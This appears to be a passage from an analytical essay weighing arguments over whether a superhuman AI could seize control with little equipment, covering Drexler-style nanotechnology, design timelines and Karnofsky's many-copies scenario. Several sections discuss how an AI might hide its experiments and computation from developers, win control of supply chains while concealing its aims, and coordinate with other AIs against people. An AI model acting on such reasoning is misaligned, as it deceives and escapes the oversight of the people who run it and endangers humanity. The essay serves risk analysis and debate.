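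A recipe for ruin would also not be enough for a takeover. An AI depends on power stations and chip plants that people run, so an AI that wanted to survive would need a replacement for them before it harmed anyone. *Contra EY* separately argues that an AI that doesn't care whether it survives could only do things that people could already do without it, or things that would take decades of trial and error to develop. A commenter replies that a person could also work out a million digits of pi by hand, but speed and scale can turn something possible in theory into a real danger.

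The self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's story would both defeat humanity and replace its industry, so it matters a great deal whether anyone could build them.

### The state of molecular nanotechnology

The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed in the 1980s that factories could shrink to the scale of molecules, with tiny gears, belts and arms that put each piece of a product exactly where it belongs. In the early 2000s, a small group of researchers called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build one. Its *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine, perhaps small enough for a desk, that would turn a simple fuel such as natural gas into diamond-like products. Even as imagined, the machine needs electricity and a cooling system, which makes it much closer to an appliance than to something that could live in the wild.

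Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but people dispute whether anyone could build machines that do it much better. A sceptical essay, *grey goo is unlikely*, goes through the proposed improvements one by one. For example, most 3D printers melt their material, but a microscopic machine could not keep one part hot and another cold, because heat spreads too quickly over such short distances. A machine made largely of a rare element would have difficulty getting enough of it to copy itself, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. These objections rule out some designs, but a machine made mostly of carbon that worked at a single temperature would avoid both.

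In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal reviewed the Collaboration's progress up to 2023. The Collaboration planned to place atoms on diamond one step at a time, then assemble complex structures under the control of a program, then do this many times in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. It expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every paper on the Collaboration's list was theoretical or computational. The only experimental team to join, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months.

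Moriarty's team had trouble seeing its work at the atomic scale. According to titotal, only one group had ever imaged the diamond surface in question clearly enough to show its atoms. Without such an image, experimenters can't tell whether an atom has ended up in the right place. The team moved to silicon, which is easier to work with, and built an atomic-scale mechanical switch.

The theorists had meanwhile simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one set of simulations, the best version pulled the atoms back off the surface four times out of five. In a later, more advanced simulation, it left them in place every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. Neither result could have shown that the surface was so hard to see. An AI that knew the microscopy literature well might have avoided this problem by choosing silicon at the start. But it would then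 have faced whatever problems come after placing the first few atoms, which nobody has got far enough to write about.

titotal guesses that, at the present rate of research, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away, if it is possible at all. A commenter objects that this forecast is about human researchers, while the dispute is about a superintelligence. titotal replies that the physical difficulties are relevant to anyone who tries to build it.

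The 60-year figure is very weak evidence of how fast an AI could go, because hardly anyone works on the problem (another commenter knows of two or three companies that do). Ten months of work by one team can't show that something is impossible. Experts have also been wrong about much larger projects. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. But the history makes it hard to treat such machines as a known technology that needs only a good enough designer, as Yudkowsky tends to do in his story.

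### How long the design would take

The estimate in *Contra EY* that an AI would need human help for at least 30 years rests on these cases.

| Invention | Counted from | Counted to | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | the Wright brothers' first work | mass production | 27 |
| Submarine | a working model in 1800 | one that could sink a warship | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's relativity paper | Hiroshima | 40 |
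| mRNA vaccine | first synthetic mRNA | mass production | 36 |
| LED lighting | experimental lamps | useful commercial lighting | at least 30 |

These figures depend heavily on the starting date. Einstein's 1905 paper did not show how to release the energy in an atom. Chemists in Berlin discovered the splitting of uranium, which made the bomb possible, in December 1938. The first bomb exploded less than seven years later, in July 1945.

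*Contra EY* acknowledges that people sometimes work much faster, as when Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days. It excludes such cases because they relied on decades of earlier work, and compares molecular machines to the Wright brothers' aeroplane instead. A commenter points out that an AI would inherit everything people have already learned, so it matters whether that knowledge is enough to build such machines. The Nanofactory Collaboration's slow progress suggests that the Wright brothers are the better comparison. But an AI would not have to wait for investors to become interested or for each generation of engineers to learn the subject, and those delays probably account for many of the years in the table.

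Another commenter doubts that people would survive more than a year after the arrival of an AI that could plan and reason as well as most accountants. Neither the one year nor the 30 is based on a calculation of which experiments an AI would need and how long each would take. Nobody can make that calculation yet, because nobody knows what the machine would look like.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, draws a different lesson from the Manhattan Project. Even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century, the project took about 100,000 people several years. Grace argues that people who expect an AI slightly smarter than a human to invent a new superweapon confuse what one person can do with what a society can do, and so overestimate what it can do by a factor of about 100,000. This is convincing for an AI that is only slightly superhuman and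 works alone, but less convincing for one that runs as a million copies.

The same project also offers some support for Yudkowsky. Nobody had tested the complete uranium bomb before the attack on Hiroshima. Its designers trusted it because it was simple, while the more complicated plutonium bomb needed a full test in New Mexico. So people have built a revolutionary weapon that worked the first time, but they had tested its parts, could choose a simple design, and had factories to make the enriched uranium.

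titotal's judgement is harsher than the one in *Contra EY*. It divides Yudkowsky's story into five tasks and asks of each whether an AI could manage it in the first few tries, with almost no experiments:

- Deceiving the suppliers and the helper should be easy.
- Designing proteins that form a working factory is unlikely to succeed. The AI would have to predict how the factory responds to signals from outside, which runs into the same problem as calculating band gaps.
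- Getting that factory to build a better one is also too hard to calculate perfectly, but mistakes there would cost little, so titotal lets it pass.
- Making a weapon that works on every human body is probably too hard to calculate.
- Coordinating an attack across the whole planet is probably too hard as well.

titotal puts the chance that at least one of these tasks is beyond practical calculation at over 99%, and calls the individual verdicts guesses. The 99% sounds more extreme than the guesses behind it. If the three doubtful tasks are independent, it is enough to give each a chance of about one in five, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.8%. Someone who gave each of them an even chance would conclude that the plan fails 87.5% of the time.

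Two of the three doubtful tasks are also hard mainly because they require killing everyone at once, which an AI that wanted control wouldn't need to do. titotal accepts this and says the argument doesn't rule out world domination by some other plan.

### Secrecy against testing

According to titotal, if the AI does need experiments, its plan takes longer, can go wrong and can be discovered. When a mixture of proteins fails to form a factory, for example, the AI has to find out why. It may need a laboratory for that, which requires a building, staff who might become suspicious, and a believable explanation of what they are doing there.

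If each test has a chance d of exposing the plan, the AI stays hidden through n tests with a probability of

(1 − d)^n.

| Number of tests | 0.1% risk per test | 1% risk per test | 5% risk per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |

Reducing the number of tests is therefore worth much more to an AI in hiding than to an ordinary company. Cutting 1,000 tests to ten saves a drug developer money, but for a hidden AI that runs a 1% risk of discovery with each test, the same cut raises the chance of staying undiscovered from almost nothing to about 90%. An AI that still needs some tests could therefore stay hidden while carrying out a plan that would almost certainly expose a less capable one.

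An AI could also lower the risk of each test. Most laboratory work looks unremarkable to outsiders, and TSMC appears to have made millions of chips for a customer it was not allowed to supply before anyone noticed. The risk would be much higher for any test that harmed people. titotal thinks a plan to kill everyone would need such tests, perhaps many, and suggests watching for them.

The AI would also have to hide its calculations. titotal points out that an AI model that secretly spent half its computing power on proteins would look slow and expensive, so its developers might delete it or investigate. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* says that good simulations in quantum chemistry can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. A commenter replies that a patient AI could wait weeks or even months. After a few years, though, it might have to compete with newer AIs with their own plans.

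An AI might avoid the problem by testing in the open. In the future that *Contra EY* describes as most likely, the AI spends decades persuading people to let it run supply chains and carry out complex experiments, supposedly to improve their lives, and attacks only when it no longer needs them. It has to hide its aims but not its experiments. But by the time it attacks, it controls an enormous amount of equipment, so this is not a low-capital takeover.

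Discovery helps only if people respond. titotal expects a failed attempt to lead to stricter rules, closer monitoring and more safety research, making the next attempt harder. A critic replies that developers would build a more capable AI, so surviving one attempt doesn't show that people would survive the next. They disagree about whether people's defences or AIs' abilities would grow faster. Nielsen thinks societies usually cope with new technologies by dealing with problems as they arise, but that this could fail if a danger appears too suddenly for institutions to adapt. The scenario without any testing is the most sudden, so people would have the least chance to respond to it.

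### One story among many

Yudkowsky offers his story as an example and a lower bound on what a superhuman AI could do. His defenders can therefore give up the nanomachines and still hold that an AI would find some other way. Commenters on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* use the example of a ship to argue about whether this is fair. Alice warns ten times that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, she says it will hit a sandbar instead. One commenter thinks the passengers should now worry at least slightly less. Another replies that Alice was really warning about a saboteur, and that the boilers were only one possible target.

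Some simple arithmetic helps here. Suppose that a plan has five steps and that each has an even chance of being possible. If the steps are independent, the whole plan has a chance of 0.5^5, or about 3%. If there are twenty independent plans of this kind, the chance that at least one is possible is

1 − (1 − 0.03125)^20,

or about 47%. Defenders are right that a long list of unlikely plans can add up to a serious danger. Crossing one plan off the list lowers the total only from 47% to 45%.

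But an author who gives one example probably picks a good one. If Yudkowsky's plan had a 20% chance of working and the other nineteen had 3% each, ruling his out would lower the chance that at least one works from 56% to 45%. So the passengers should worry a little less about the ship, and how much less depends on how good Alice's first example seemed.

The chance that at least one plan works is lower if the plans share a step. Suppose all twenty require the AI to design a new kind of machine with almost no testing, and there is an even chance that this is possible. The total falls from 47% to 36%, and adding more plans that need the same step can't raise it above 50%. If the shared step has only a 10% chance, the total is 7% and can't exceed 10%. Moriarty's trouble with diamond therefore counts against a single plan, while good evidence that new machines can't work without testing would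 count against nearly all the low-capital plans.

Dependence between the steps can also make a plan more likely to succeed. All five steps may depend on one unknown, such as how far the AI exceeds human level. If an AI that can manage one step can manage them all, a single plan has a 50% chance of success, rather than the 3% it would have if the steps were independent.

An AI benefits from a workable plan only if it can tell which plan works. If the percentages only describe what people don't know, and a superhuman AI could work out the answers by thinking, then its chance of success is 47%. If the AI also can't tell without testing, it has to pick one of the twenty plans, and its chance of success is 3%. It could try several, but each failure might alert people to the next attempt.

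A commenter on *Contra EY* expects an AI to combine many different attacks, none sure to succeed, until people can't keep up. Another points out that this differs from Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on a single attack that nobody sees coming. If people can see the attacks, they have time to switch off computers, and an AI without much equipment would probably struggle to survive that.

### Whether anyone could test the argument

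In a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, objects that their theory makes predictions only about superintelligent systems that don't exist yet, so nothing observed today could count against it. Mechanize has a commercial interest in faster AI progress, but the objection still deserves an answer. It is mainly about what AIs would want, though it also applies to the low-capital argument, because whenever an AI fails to design something on the first try, a defender can say that a more intelligent one would have succeeded.

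The sceptics' figures have the same weakness. Nobody can check the 30 years in *Contra EY* or titotal's 99% before a superhuman AI exists.

Researchers could still test parts of the argument safely by asking an AI to design harmless molecular devices, starting with a simple switch and gradually adding parts. They would publish the AI's predictions, and a laboratory would build each device once. If every part works 90% of the time, a device with ten independent parts works about 35% of the time. At 99% per part, it works about 90% of the time. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if newer AI systems could add more parts without failing more often, and titotal's would if nearly every complicated device failed on the first try, whichever system had designed it. In an early result of this kind, about one in six of Chai Discovery's antibody designs bound its target, though binding is a much simpler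 task than building something.

Testing whether a recipe for ruin exists would be far more dangerous, because the only way to confirm one might be to follow it. That part of the argument will probably remain a matter of judgement.

Mechanize also expects a long intermediate stage in which AI, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. During that stage, people could notice problems and correct them. One critic of the company's reply notes that an AI that knows it would lose has no reason to try to take over. If so, the absence of takeover attempts during this stage would be poor evidence that the AIs are friendly. The stage would provide better evidence about what they can do, since developers can measure whether an AI's designs work without relying on its honesty.

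### Many AIs with plenty of equipment

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky describes a takeover that requires no brilliant invention. The AIs have roughly human skills, but they are at least about as numerous as people and work together against humanity. In that case, he writes, "we've got a civilization-level problem".

Karnofsky bases his estimate on the computing power needed to create such an AI. Running a finished model takes about a third as much calculation per token as training it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in three months. The same chips could then process about 90 trillion tokens in the next three months, or a trillion a day. If each copy needed a million tokens a day to do one person's work, the developer could run a million copies at once. That figure is optimistic, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train.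 Karnofsky assumed a much larger training run and estimated that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

A million workers are comparable to a large company, and several hundred million to the workforce of a continent. Grace argues more generally that AI systems that together are only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably can't take over the world, while ones as capable as a million human civilisations probably can. Where real systems fall between these extremes is an empirical question that depends mostly on how many chips there are, so in this scenario the AIs are dangerous because of capital.

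In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs can run as many experiments as human scientists do, in the laboratories where people have put them to work, so they don't have to replace experiments with thought. They also don't need to discover a recipe for ruin, because such a large population of AIs could do a great deal with existing technology. Doubts about nanomachines and about designs that work on the first try therefore hardly affect his argument.

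The argument also assumes that the AIs want the same thing, or at least cooperate, and that they can hide this from the people who run them. titotal expects AIs with different aims to be rivals, and thinks people could use some of them to watch the others. The equipment also belongs to somebody else at first. Grace points out that AI systems generally work without wages, so the money they earn goes to their owners. They might own nothing and have few legal rights, and people could refuse to give them more. But an AI that runs a power grid or a factory has some control over it even without owning it, and the owner may find the AI very expensive to switch off.

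*Contra EY* comes close to this position. It rejects the quick version of Yudkowsky's story but concludes that he will probably be right in the long run, once people have let AI take over the supply chains. Checking who orders custom proteins might stop an AI that has little money and works in secret, but it would do little to stop one that people had already put in charge of the laboratory.
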